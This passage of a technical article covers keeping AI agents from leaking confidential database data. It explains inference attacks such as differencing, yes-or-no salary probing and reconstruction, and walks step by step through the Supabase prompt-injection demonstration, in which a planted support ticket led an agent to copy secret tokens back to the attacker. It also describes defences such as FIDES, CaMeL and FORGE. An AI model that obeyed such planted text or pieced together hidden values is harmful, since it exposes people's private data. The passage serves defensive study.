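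Hidden rows can also leak without appearing in a result, through user-defined functions, exceptions and error messages (Kabra, Ramamurthy and Sudarshan, 2006). To save time, a database may test a condition from the user's query before the rule on rows. If that condition contains a calculation that fails for a certain amount, an error reveals that some sale has that amount, even if the sale is in South. A user-defined function could copy each value it receives elsewhere.

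Kabra and colleagues therefore define when a plan for running a query is safe from such functions, and propose ways to generate safe plans. PostgreSQL takes a similar precaution for row-level security and for views marked as security barriers. It applies the rule before running any function from the user's query, unless an administrator has declared that function free of leaks. This can slow queries because the database can't always use the fastest order.

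Timing is harder to hide, because a query may take longer when many hidden rows match its conditions, and an agent can repeat it as often as its limits allow. Blockaid assumes that users do not exploit such side channels. Error messages are easier to control. The program that runs the agent's queries can pass on errors about spelling and missing columns, which the model needs to correct its SQL, and replace errors caused by stored values with a general message.

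## Limiting how records are combined and what many answers reveal together

The North manager can see average salaries only through a view the company prepared, which has one average per department, so the manager can't get the average salary of the Design staff who have made a sale. If the company opened the salary column to the agent's queries, the agent could calculate any average, but the company would then need a rule that every figure in a result must combine several people's salaries. Rules on rows and columns can't express this because they control which data a query reads, not how the query combines it.

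### Rules about combining data within one query

Data Flow Control, which Summers developed with Eugene Wu at Columbia University, is a method for writing such rules and checking them while a query runs. The rules apply to provenance, the record of which stored rows contributed to each row of a result. Suppose employee 7 made sales 1 and 2, and a query joins the two tables to add up what this employee sold. In the usual notation, multiplication means that the result needs both rows, and addition means that several combinations contribute to it:

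$$e_7 s_1 + e_7 s_2$$

The database may instead add up the two sales first and join the total to the employee afterwards, because that is faster. The provenance is then

$$e_7 (s_1 + s_2)$$

The two expressions are equal, as in ordinary algebra, but the first contains four symbols and the second three. Data Flow Control multiplies out the brackets so that the database's choice of steps doesn't affect a policy. The result is always the same two products, $e_7 s_1$ and $e_7 s_2$. A policy can calculate counts, sums or maximums from these products as if they were rows of a small table.

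A basic policy has three parts: the tables it concerns, a condition on the provenance, and what to do with a result that fails. This one requires at least four people behind every row of a result:

```
SOURCE employees
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT employees.emp_id) >= 4
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

REMOVE deletes the failing row from the result, and KILL would cancel the whole query with an error. An optional DIMENSION clause lets the condition refer to other tables, such as a list of users and their roles, so the company could exempt its payroll staff.

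| What the query returns | People behind each row | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average salary by department | 5 for Design | Design's average stays |
| Average salary for one chosen employee | 1 | Removed |
| Every name and salary | 1 | All rows removed |
| Highest salary in Design | 5 | 88 thousand, one person's salary |
| Every name and department | 1 | All rows removed, although the manager may see them |

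The last two outcomes are wrong. The maximum passes because five people contribute to it, so the company needs another rule about which calculations may use the salary column. The list of names fails because the policy covers the whole employees table. Moving salaries to their own table would fix that. A policy can also check which columns the current query uses, as Summers shows for lending decisions that must not depend on race or religion.

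Like row-level security, REMOVE can also leave out data without the agent noticing. If Legal has three employees, the query returns every department's average except Legal's. KILL is clearer, but the manager would lose the other departments' averages too.

Policies can also forbid combining tables. A policy that lists two source tables applies only to queries that use both, so the financial firm in the earlier example could block joins between advisory and trading data while still allowing queries on each table alone.

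### How Passant checks a policy

The obvious way to enforce such a policy is to record the complete provenance of each result and then inspect it. Summers puts the cost of recording provenance at anywhere from 20% to a 10,000-fold slowdown. Passant, the program that enforces the policies, instead rewrites the query so that the database calculates the condition along with the answer. For average salaries by department, the rewritten query is equivalent to this:

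```sql
SELECT department, AVG(salary)
FROM employees
GROUP BY department
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT emp_id) >= 4;
```

GROUP BY produces one result for each department, and HAVING keeps only the groups that meet the condition. In a query with joins and nested calculations, Passant attaches the values it needs to the rows where the database first reads them, then combines those values at every join and aggregate. This works for calculations the database can build from partial results, such as sums, counts and maximums. For other calculations, Passant uses a slower method that reads some tables twice.

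Summers tested Passant on DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server with TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business queries. With one policy enforced, the average overhead was close to zero, and the checked queries ran slightly faster overall than the originals. On a larger database in DuckDB, the overhead stayed below 10% for every query except one, whose EXISTS condition Passant had to turn into a join. Recording the full provenance slowed some of the same queries by 2,000% to 75,000%.

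These figures come from a policy that needed only a maximum and never removed a row. The policy for salaries could take longer, because to count distinct people the database has to keep track of whom it has already counted. The number of policies matters less. If every employee set a personal minimum group size, the database would need to check only the largest, and with this shortcut the running time stayed the same for up to a million policies.

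Summers also tried giving a language model the query and the first 100 rows of its result and asking whether they met the policy. This was orders of magnitude slower, and the model's judgements became less reliable as the number of policies grew.

Passant sits between the agent and the database, so it protects nothing if the agent can connect by another route. It supports only queries whose results never shrink when someone adds data. This excludes "Which employees in North have made no sale?" because the answer depends on missing rows. Researchers have no generally accepted definition of provenance for such queries. Passant also doesn't support recursive queries, which refer to their own results. A company would have to refuse these unsupported queries or check them another way, since an agent could use any unchecked kind to avoid the policy.

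The policies also apply to only one query at a time. The financial firm's agent could fetch the advisory data with one query and the trading data with another, then match the rows itself. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), including Summers and Wu, call for controls that also cover the files, services and memory an agent uses between queries.

### What two permitted averages reveal

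Suppose the minimum of four people is in force. The agent asks for the average salary in Design and gets 60 thousand. It then asks for the average in Design without the director and gets 53 thousand. Five people contribute to the first figure and four to the second, so both queries pass. Subtracting one total from the other gives the director's salary, in thousands:

$$5 \times 60 - 4 \times 53 = 300 - 212 = 88$$

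This method is called differencing. A minimum of five would block the second query, but differencing works on groups of any size. In a company with 2,000 employees, the agent could ask for the total salary of everybody and then of everybody except the director, which is still a group of 1,999. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* gives a medical example that counts the people in a database who have the sickle cell trait and the people with the trait who are not named X.

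The agent can work out one person's salary without trying to single anyone out. Suppose the director is the only member of Design who works in North, and the manager asks for average salaries by department and region. The policy removes the figure for Design in North, which covers one person, and keeps the average of 53 thousand for the four people in South. If the agent also has Design's overall average, it can calculate the director's salary, and it may do so just to complete the table.

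The view of departmental averages prevents this because its groups are fixed and don't overlap. But their membership changes when people join or leave. If the director resigns and Design's average falls from 60 to 53 thousand, anyone who read the view before and after and knows the department's size can do the same subtraction. The manager knows the size from the list of names. Rounding each average to the nearest thousand would help a little, since the result could then be wrong by up to 4.5 thousand.

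### Finding a salary with yes-or-no questions

Some companies might let queries filter by salary but never return salaries. The manager could then ask how many sales the better-paid staff made. An agent can also use such a filter to find one person's salary, by asking for the director's name only if the director's salary is at least some amount. If the result is empty, the salary is below that amount.

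If a salary is a whole number of thousands from 0 to 127, it has 128 possible values. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining values, so seven questions are enough to identify it, because 2⁷ = 128.

| Does the director earn at least … thousand? | Answer | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | Yes | 64 to 127 |
| 96 | No | 64 to 95 |
| 80 | Yes | 80 to 95 |
| 88 | Yes | 88 to 95 |
| 92 | No | 88 to 91 |
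| 90 | No | 88 or 89 |
| 89 | No | 88 |

More precision costs little. Seventeen questions distinguish more than 131,000 values, enough to find the salary to the last unit of currency.

A minimum group size blocks these queries because each answer covers only one person. But the agent can add other people to the group. If 30 people work in Sales, it can count everyone who either works in Sales or is the director and earns at least 64 thousand. The count is 31 if the director earns that much and 30 otherwise, and both counts exceed the minimum.

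Sometimes a user can work out a hidden value from visible ones without asking a series of questions. If everyone in a pay grade earns the same and a manager can see all the grades, hiding one employee's salary is useless when a colleague's salary in that grade is visible. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (2022) describes a method that checks for such links in the data actually stored, so a query can still return other people's values when they don't reveal the hidden one. The paper contrasts this with an older test that rejects a view if it could leak a secret in any possible database. That test suits data about to be published, but as access control it would block a lot of harmless access.

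### Refusing a query because of earlier ones

A system could use query auditing, which means keeping a history of queries and refusing any new one whose answer would complete a calculation like those above. For example, if the system had already released Design's average, it would refuse to release Design's average excluding the director.

Which questions the auditor refuses depends on the order in which the agent asks them. If the agent first asks for the average without the director, the auditor must later refuse Design's average, even though company policy expressly allows the manager to see it.

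An auditor also has to take into account which values are possible. An example in Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, works like this when the secret is whether each of four employees is on sick leave:

- Exactly one of Ana, Ben and Dev is on leave.
- Exactly one of Ben and Cleo is on leave.
- Exactly one of Ana and Cleo is on leave.

If Cleo were at work, both Ana and Ben would be on leave, which contradicts the first answer. So Cleo is on leave, Ana and Ben are not, and Dev must be the one person on leave in the first group. An auditor that treated the entries as arbitrary numbers would find many solutions, so it would permit all three queries.

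Refusing to answer a query can also reveal confidential data. Suppose the three people in Legal each earn 60 thousand. The agent asks for their total salary, gets 180 thousand, and then asks for the highest salary. If the highest were above 60 thousand, the auditor would answer, because the agent could not tell who earned it. But the highest is exactly 60 thousand, which would reveal that all three earn the same amount, so the auditor refuses. The agent can work out that this is the only reason for a refusal, so it learns all three salaries anyway.

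Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim described this problem, which earlier designs had overlooked, in a 2005 paper. Kenthapadi writes in a doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, that an attacker could have used some of the earlier auditors to uncover the data of a large fraction of the people in a database.

The remedy is called simulatable auditing. The auditor decides whether to answer using only the new question and the user's earlier questions and answers, without using the true answer to the new question. The user could have predicted any refusal, so it reveals nothing new. In the Legal example, the auditor would refuse to give the highest salary whenever it had released the total, whatever the three people earn. This method leads to more refusals, most of them in cases where the answer would have been harmless. Blockaid, the program described earlier that compares queries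 with permitted views, follows the same principle.

*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead calculates everything that each refusal reveals and treats it as known when judging the next query. This requires solving a series of optimisation problems, and auditing is generally slow. *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes existing methods as slow and memory-intensive when queries can aggregate any group. Dwork calls monitoring query histories computationally infeasible. Auditing seems practical when an agent can request only a few fixed kinds of total, but much less so when it can write any SQL.

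### Adding noise to the answers

Differential privacy adds a little randomness to each answer, enough to hide any one person's contribution. In a large group, this randomness hardly affects the total.

Dwork defines it by comparing two databases, D and D′, that differ in at most one row. A randomised method K gives ε-differential privacy if, for all such pairs and every set S of possible outputs,

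$$\Pr[K(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[K(D') \in S]$$

For ε = 0.5, the factor on the right is about 1.65, so removing the director's row would change the probability of any answer the manager receives by at most a factor of 1.65 in either direction. A smaller ε gives more protection. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question and suggests values such as 0.01, 0.1 or, in some cases, ln 2 (about 0.7) or ln 3 (about 1.1).

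For sums and counts, the standard technique is the Laplace mechanism:

1. Find the sensitivity Δ, the most that one row can change the true answer. If the system counts every salary above 100 thousand as 100 thousand, Δ for a sum of salaries is 100 thousand.
2. Divide by ε to get the scale b = Δ/ε. For ε = 0.5, b is 200 thousand.
3. Draw a random number z from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

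$$p(z) = \frac{1}{2b} e^{-|z|/b}$$

4. Add it to the true sum and return the result.

This meets the definition because one row shifts the true sum by at most Δ, and a shift of Δ changes the density at any point by at most a factor of $e^{\Delta/b} = e^{\varepsilon}$. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 · b, which is about 283 thousand here.

Dividing the noisy sum by the number of people gives an average. For the five people in Design, the typical error is about 57,000, almost as much as the true average of 60,000, so the answer is useless. For 2,000 people, the typical error is about 140, which hardly matters. No mechanism avoids this conflict between accuracy and privacy for Design, because an accurate average over five people has to depend noticeably on each of them.

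In the large group, differencing fails because of the noise. If the agent subtracts the noisy total without the director from the noisy total for everyone, the typical error is about 400 thousand, far more than the 88 thousand the agent is trying to find.

The protection weakens with every answer. Under the simplest rule, basic composition, the values of ε add up, so 20 questions at 0.5 each use a total of 10. The factor in the definition is then about 22,000, which leaves almost no protection. A system therefore sets a budget for ε and stops answering when it is used up. This refusal reveals no salaries, unlike one from an ordinary auditor, because it depends on the number of questions and not on the data.

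An agent can use much less of the privacy budget by grouping its questions. Suppose it wants the total salary in each of 20 departments. Asking 20 unrelated questions at 0.5 units each uses 10 units. But each employee belongs to one department, so adding or removing a person changes only one total. A single query for all 20 totals therefore has the same sensitivity as a query for one, and uses 0.5 units.

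The definition protects one row, which is one person in the employees table but one sale in the sales table. For a group of rows, the exponent is multiplied by the number of rows. An employee with 50 sales would therefore have a weaker guarantee, with an exponent of 50 × 0.5 = 25, unless the system calculated the sensitivity for each person's combined sales.

Differential privacy also does not stop someone from combining an accurate average with outside knowledge to learn about a person. In Dwork's example, someone who knows that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can work out Turing's height from a database of average heights, even if Turing is not in it.

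NIST, the US standards agency, considers differential privacy relatively mature but warns that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives the agency's advice on assessing vendors' promises, such as a claim that software makes it impossible to identify anyone in the data. For an agent, the useful questions to ask a vendor are what the value of ε is, what counts as one row, and when the privacy budget resets.

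### When an agent asks thousands of questions

A person who wanted the director's salary would have to think of the right questions and type them. An agent can run thousands of queries in one session, and some will overlap even when nobody intends harm.

Adding noise of a fixed size without a budget fails quickly under these conditions, because if the system draws new noise each time, the agent can repeat a question and average the answers. After 80,000 repetitions, the typical error in Design's total salary falls from 283 thousand to 1 thousand. Dwork points out that returning a stored answer to a repeated question doesn't solve this, because no program can always recognise that two differently written SQL queries are equivalent.

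Combining the answers to different questions reveals even more. Take a table that records whether each of 2,000 employees has a certain illness, and a system that answers count queries with an error of at most 4. Suppose an attacker could ask about every possible group. The attacker writes down a candidate table and discards it if any of its counts differs from the system's answer by more than 4. This never rules out the true table, because its counts are always within 4 of the answers.

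Any other candidate that survives must be close to the true data. Among the people who are truly healthy, the candidate's count and the true count are each within 4 of the same answer, so the candidate can be wrong about at most 8 of them. The same holds for those who are ill, so the candidate is wrong about at most 16 of the 2,000 people in total.

Nobody can ask about every group, but Dwork reports stronger results that need far fewer questions. If the noise is much smaller than the square root of the number of people (which is about 45 here), it can be enough to ask a number of random questions proportional to the number of people. An agent could do this with modest effort, though it would be an unreasonable amount of work for a person.

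*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes an attack of this kind on Diffix, a system that added noise to counts and suppressed small ones. The attacker collects many noisy counts and computes a table that fits them. In further simulations with a similar system, an ordinary laptop computed each table in less than four seconds.

A total budget prevents this, but the noise must then grow with the number of questions. The table shows the typical error in an average salary over 2,000 people if all the questions together may use ε = 0.5:

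| Number of questions | Typical error in each average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 141 |
| 20 | 2,828 |
| 200 | 28,284 |
| 1,000 | 141,421 |

With 200 questions, the error is almost half of a 60 thousand salary. More refined accounting than basic composition reduces the noise for long series of questions, usually with a slightly weaker guarantee, but the number of accurate answers is still limited.

Several users can also pool their answers. If one manager's agent asks for Design's average and another's asks for the average without the director, an auditor that keeps a separate history for each user will permit both. Separate budgets have the same weakness, since ten managers with a budget of 10 each can together obtain answers with a total ε of 100.

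The safe arrangement is for everyone who might exchange answers to share one history or budget for the data. But then a single agent that retries a badly written query can use up what the others need. Automated retries are common, so a company would at least have to check each query for errors before counting it against the budget.

For most companies it seems better to calculate a noisy table of common figures once, such as total salary by department and by region, and let agents query that table. Releasing the table discloses some information about individuals, and each update discloses more. Further calculations on the released figures disclose nothing more, however many agents make them and whoever compares the results. As with ready-made queries, agents can't answer questions the table doesn't cover. Figures for small departments such as Design would still be too noisy to use, so the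 company has to decide whether the manager needs an exact average for five people. If it provides one, it accepts that someone may work out a salary.

### Training a model to notice inference

The methods so far treat the agent as a source of queries, but researchers have also tried to train the model that writes the SQL to recognise when a series of questions could reveal a secret. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a text-to-SQL model the database structure, the rules in plain language, the earlier questions with their SQL, and the new question. The model then either writes a query or refuses.

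One example is a rule that nobody may see students' names together with their learning disabilities. A model can easily refuse a direct request for both, but it is harder to spot a complementary query, in which the user asks for a list of all students and later for a list of those without a learning disability. The user can then identify the students who have one by checking which names are missing from the second list.

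Few real examples of such conversations exist, so Liu and colleagues generated them. They had a language model find plausible secrets in synthetic databases and write series of queries, based on nine patterns, that reveal those secrets. For comparison, they made harmless series, some by changing a crucial query so that the attack no longer worked. They added reasoning about safety and SQL, then trained small models on the result. In a second stage, each model produced several answers to each question, and the training favoured answers with both the right decision and SQL that returned the right data.

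Two tests measured how often a model correctly judged whether to answer. SecureSQL has 932 samples, mostly about single questions, and ShieldSQL has 540 samples with conversations of several turns.

| Model | SecureSQL | ShieldSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained for this task | 54.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with SafeNLIDB | 64.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained for this task | 52.2% | 69.1% |
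| Qwen2.5 7B with SafeNLIDB | 63.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.2% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.6% | 79.4% |

With this training, small models that a company can run on its own machines did better than much larger ones. Llama improved by 32 percentage points on ShieldSQL but by less than 10 on SecureSQL. Liu and colleagues generated ShieldSQL with the same process as their training data and then refined it by hand, so the SecureSQL gain is probably a better estimate of how much the training helps against unfamiliar attacks.

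GPT-4o recognised 92% of the complementary queries in ShieldSQL but only half of the attacks that draw conclusions from aggregates, the kind that reveals the director's salary. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may well do better at this arithmetic. Most of the tested methods also became less accurate as conversations grew longer, though SafeNLIDB largely kept its accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also scored how useful the answers were, deducting points when a model was too permissive or too cautious. Llama's score on ShieldSQL rose from −43.9 to −13.8 after training, so even the trained model lost more points than it earned.

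A model that makes the wrong decision in about 15% of cases is too unreliable to enforce a boundary that an agent can test repeatedly. Its decisions also depend only on the conversation it receives. If the manager gets Design's average salary in one chat and asks for the average without the director in another, the model can't detect the subtraction because the second chat doesn't include the first answer. Such a model is more useful for warning honest users when their agent is about to combine two harmless answers that together reveal a salary.

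## Controlling where query results go

The North manager may read North's sales and every ticket, so an agent working for the manager may read both. Once the database returns the rows, they enter the model's context (its input text), and rules on rows and columns no longer apply to them. The agent can put them into an email, a reply to a customer or a web address it opens. If a ticket contains an instruction to add North's sales total to the reply and the agent follows it, the customer learns that the total is 400,000, even though the database permitted every query.

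### The Supabase demonstration

In July 2025 General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated such a leak with the MCP server of Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The database held support tickets and a table of secret tokens for connecting to other services. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes the steps:

1. An attacker files a support ticket that contains instructions for an AI agent.
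2. A developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket through the MCP server, using a database role that skips row-level security.
4. The agent follows the instructions, reads the table of tokens and adds its contents to the ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root: Lessons from the Supabase MCP Data Leak*, the support staff in this scenario could not read the tokens. The developer's agent could read them, so the attack violated no database permission.

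A role that could read only the tickets would have stopped this attack. Identity propagation might not have stopped it, because it would have replaced the server's broad role with the developer's own rights, and a developer who maintains those connections may well be allowed to read the tokens. The query would then have succeeded under the developer's name. The database can check whether the developer may read the tokens, but it cannot check whether the agent will show them to a customer.

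### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent can read private data.
- It reads text that an attacker could have written.
- It can send information to a place the attacker can see.

Users often create this combination themselves by connecting several tools. Supabase's server met all three conditions on its own because it could read the tokens, read the tickets and write to the tickets. Its read-only mode prevents the writing, as Willison points out, but the same agent may have another way to send data. For example, it can put the stolen data in the web address of a page it requests, an image the chat window loads or a link the user clicks.

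Supabase first tried to make the model less likely to obey planted instructions. gregnr, a Supabase engineer, said on Hacker News that the company had begun to recommend read-only mode and to wrap query results in a warning not to follow instructions inside them. The published attacks then stopped working, even on weaker models, but the engineer still called these measures mitigations.

Supabase disputed parts of the original account in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025). It said that no leak of a customer's data through MCP had been reported and that MCP does not bypass row-level security. The second claim did not hold in the demonstration, where the server's role skipped those rules. Supabase acknowledged that the server ran with higher privileges. It also acknowledged that the warnings, and experiments with models that detect dangerous text, reduced the risk without eliminating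 it.

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the live data a business runs on. That suits a developer building an application, but it doesn't help the North manager, whose questions are about live data. By July 2026 Supabase also recommended read-only mode and access to a single project as defaults, and its dashboard filled in both settings. Neither setting applied if someone typed the server's address without including them.

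Relying on the model to resist attacks is risky. Willison notes that vendors advertise products that catch "95% of attacks", which is a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying. Even a recent model, GPT-5.5, had defences that OpenAI's automated attack system GPT-Red consistently got around, according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

### Labelling data and checking it before it leaves

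Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through every step of a program, and checks them before the data leaves. Researchers developed it for ordinary software in the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents, using labels that record who may read the data and whether the data is trusted. Data counts as untrusted if an attacker could have written any of it.

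When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result may go only to people who may read both. If R₁ and R₂ are the two sets of readers, the readers of the result are

$$R = R_1 \cap R_2$$

When two pieces of data are combined, the result is trusted only if both pieces are. Anything the model writes gets the combined label of its whole context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced what it wrote.

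Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels against two rules:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may take an action with consequences, such as sending an email, only if everything that led to the decision is trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send data only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to summarise the week's tickets and email the summary to the head of sales. Each ticket may go to the staff and the customer who wrote it, so a collection of tickets from different customers may go only to the staff. One ticket contains the planted instruction to put North's sales in a reply.

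| What the agent has read so far | Who may receive what it writes | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Anyone | Yes |
| The request and the week's tickets | Staff | No |
| The request, the tickets and North's sales total | The North manager and the head of sales | No |

If the agent then tries to send the total to the customer, the attempt breaks both rules and the check blocks it. This works even if the planted text has completely misled the model.

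The email to the head of sales satisfies the permitted-flow rule, because the head of sales may read everything in it, but it breaks the trusted-action rule, because the agent writes it after reading untrusted tickets. A company that enforces both rules will block the email, even though the manager asked for it. If the company enforces only the permitted-flow rule, text planted in a ticket can still make the agent send the head of sales a misleading email, but it can't make the agent send North's sales to a customer.

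Free SQL also makes results harder to label. In the model that Costa and colleagues use, a tool's result gets the labels of everything the tool might have read. A tool named "query" might have read any table, so even North's sales total would be labeled untrusted because the untrusted tickets are in the same database. To avoid this, the company would have to label each result by the tables and columns the query actually used. It would also have to give the view of average salaries its own label, or the averages would inherit the label of the individual salaries and the manager could not receive them.

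### Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can carry out the manager's request without breaking either rule. It uses an idea that Willison proposed in 2023, the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and uses tools while a separate, quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. For the ticket summary, FIDES would work like this:

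1. The planning model reads the manager's request and writes a query for the week's tickets.
2. FIDES stores the text of the tickets in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The ticket numbers can stay visible because the company assigns them.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable.
4. The planning model calls the email tool with the head of sales as recipient and the second variable as the message. FIDES inserts the text when the tool runs.

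The planning model has chosen the action and the recipient without seeing any ticket. The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't query the sales table. The instruction can still spoil the summary, for example by making the quarantined model leave out the complaints.

Some requests need the planning model to learn something from the tickets. If the manager wants a meeting only when someone has reported a broken product, the quarantined model can return just "yes" or "no". A company can reasonably let the planning model see this answer, since one bit is too small to carry an instruction. When the planning model needs the full text, it can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and the checks restrict what it may do next.

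Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging applications. A basic agent without checks carried out 152 planted attacks, and FIDES with its checks switched off carried out 21. With checks on, none succeeded against either agent, after the researchers had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables mainly preserve the agent's usefulness. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them, using GPT-4o:

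| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing the names of variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 16% more tasks on average than the basic agent with checks. Other failures were intended and would remain even with a perfect model, such as failures on tasks that tell the agent to follow the instructions in an untrusted file.

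FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or rewrites, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's actions. If the manager asks the agent to offer customers a discount whenever North's sales fall below a target, anyone who receives the offer learns something about the sales. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent has read a secret.

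Google DeepMind's CaMeL is stricter. It turns the user's request into a program before calling any tool, and the plan cannot depend on what the tools return (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own system completed 59 and let four attacks through. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code for this test, which may account for some of the failures. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which also presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but was slower and less useful than Agent-Sentry's method.

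A fixed plan suits a task such as "summarise the tickets and email the summary", whose steps are clear from the start. It works poorly for an analyst's agent that chooses each query after seeing the last result. *DRIFT* (2025) identified six open-ended AgentDojo tasks of this kind, and CaMeL completed none of them. DRIFT's own method scored only 17.8%, so the tasks were also hard in themselves. AgentDojo may overstate how well these systems work, because its tasks take only three steps on average, according to *AgentDyn* (2026), a harder benchmark.

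### Database rules for an agent's whole run

Data Flow Control, the method that checks which rows contributed to a query's result, applies to one query at a time. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, published in September, extend it by treating the agent's run as a database. The user's request, every tool's input and every tool's output become rows in tables. When the agent wants to call a tool, the system treats the call as a new row and checks it against the policies before the tool runs. A policy for the manager's email could look like this:

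```
SINK SendEmailInput E
DIMENSION UserRequest U
CONSTRAINT E.recipient = U.recipient
ON FAIL RETRY('Email only the person the user named')
```

SINK names the table for the email tool's input, and DIMENSION makes the manager's request available for comparison. If planted text leads the agent to address the email to a customer, the check fails. RETRY then returns the message and the failed condition to the agent, which can correct the address and finish the task.

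This feedback made a large difference on AgentDyn with the model Qwen3 235B. All three ways of responding to a violation reduced successful attacks to about zero, but they had very different effects on the agent's work:

| Response to a violation | Change in tasks completed, compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2 points |
| Return a general warning | −10.5 points |
| Return the failed condition and advice | +6.5 points |

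With specific feedback, the agent completed 61% of its tasks and no attack succeeded. None of the nine other defences compared, including CaMeL, had both a high completion rate and a low attack success rate. Across four benchmarks, Environment Steering reduced the attack success rate from 30–74% to 0.2–14%.

These results depend on good policies for each task. Summers and colleagues had a language model write the policies, starting from examples that people had corrected. In AgentDyn, the information an agent needs and the planted instruction are often in the same document, so a policy can't separate them by their origin. The policies then use a language model to check whether the text contains instructions, which brings back the uncertainty that the method was meant to remove. A company's tickets have the same problem, because one ticket can contain both the complaint and the planted text.

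The system also cannot inspect what happens inside the model. One published policy searches the agent's answer for a patient's exact social security number. A similar rule for North's sales would find "400000" but miss "four hundred thousand" or "two fifths of the company's sales". Summers and colleagues leave general flows across several steps to future work, so the method currently checks each action against the run's history but does not trace everything the model does with a query result.

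*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) turns Willison's conditions into a single rule. Its monitor, FORGE, records which earlier events could have influenced an action. It blocks a message to an outsider only if both untrusted text and sensitive data influenced the message. A customer could therefore still get a reply based on their own ticket, as long as the agent had not also read the sales table.

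Tests on AgentDojo combined several policies with a prompt that repeats the user's request. With the prompt alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, and adding a provenance policy in FORGE reduced this to 0.9%. Agents completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks with the prompt alone, 62.5% with the provenance policy, and 33.2% with a conventional information-flow policy.

### What labels cost

Labels accumulate as an agent reads more data. After the manager's agent has read tickets, sales and average salaries in one chat, it is allowed to send what it writes to very few people and to take almost no actions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, where every piece of data eventually carries every label and tracking them serves no purpose. Starting a new chat clears the labels, but it also clears the context. Clearing only the labels would be unsafe, since text the agent read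 earlier can still influence it. *SPA* (2026) therefore keeps labels across a user's successive requests, and also checks data before displaying it.

The underlying problem is that a model mixes its sources. If it summarises 50 tickets and one sales figure, the summary might contain the figure, hint at it or omit it, so the safe assumption is that it contains the figure. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into a result and drops the labels of the others. In its AgentDojo tests, this removed more unnecessary labels than most competing methods, and no attack got past a check on trust. But it kept the labels for only "almost all" of the attack flows, so a company that uses such a method gives up a guarantee in return for an agent that can do more.

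When a check blocks something legitimate, a person has to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues count these approvals and argue that this is the fairer way to judge information-flow control, since many agents without it ask before every action that has consequences. They built a planner, Prudentia, that knows the rules and tries to avoid breaking them. With the model o4-mini on AgentDojo, it needed 19.2 approvals over all the tasks it completed, against 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini, the share of tasks completed without any approval was:

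| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia saves some approvals by asking the user to vouch for data instead of actions. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can declare the email trustworthy once instead of approving ten tool calls. Vouching for tickets seems riskier. The manager can easily judge a question like "Send North's sales total to customer 17?", but would have to read 200 tickets carefully to vouch for them, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Kolluri and colleagues do not offer the same shortcut for secrecy, because whether private data may go to someone depends on the situation.

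### Removing one of the three conditions

Many companies can avoid most of this by making sure that no agent meets all three of Willison's conditions. In the thread where gregnr defended Supabase's measures, a commenter called tptacek proposed one model context that reads tickets, another that can run SQL, and ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. The example company could divide the work among three agents:

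| Agent | Can read | Can send to | Condition it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket assistant | One customer's tickets | That customer | Private data the customer may not see |
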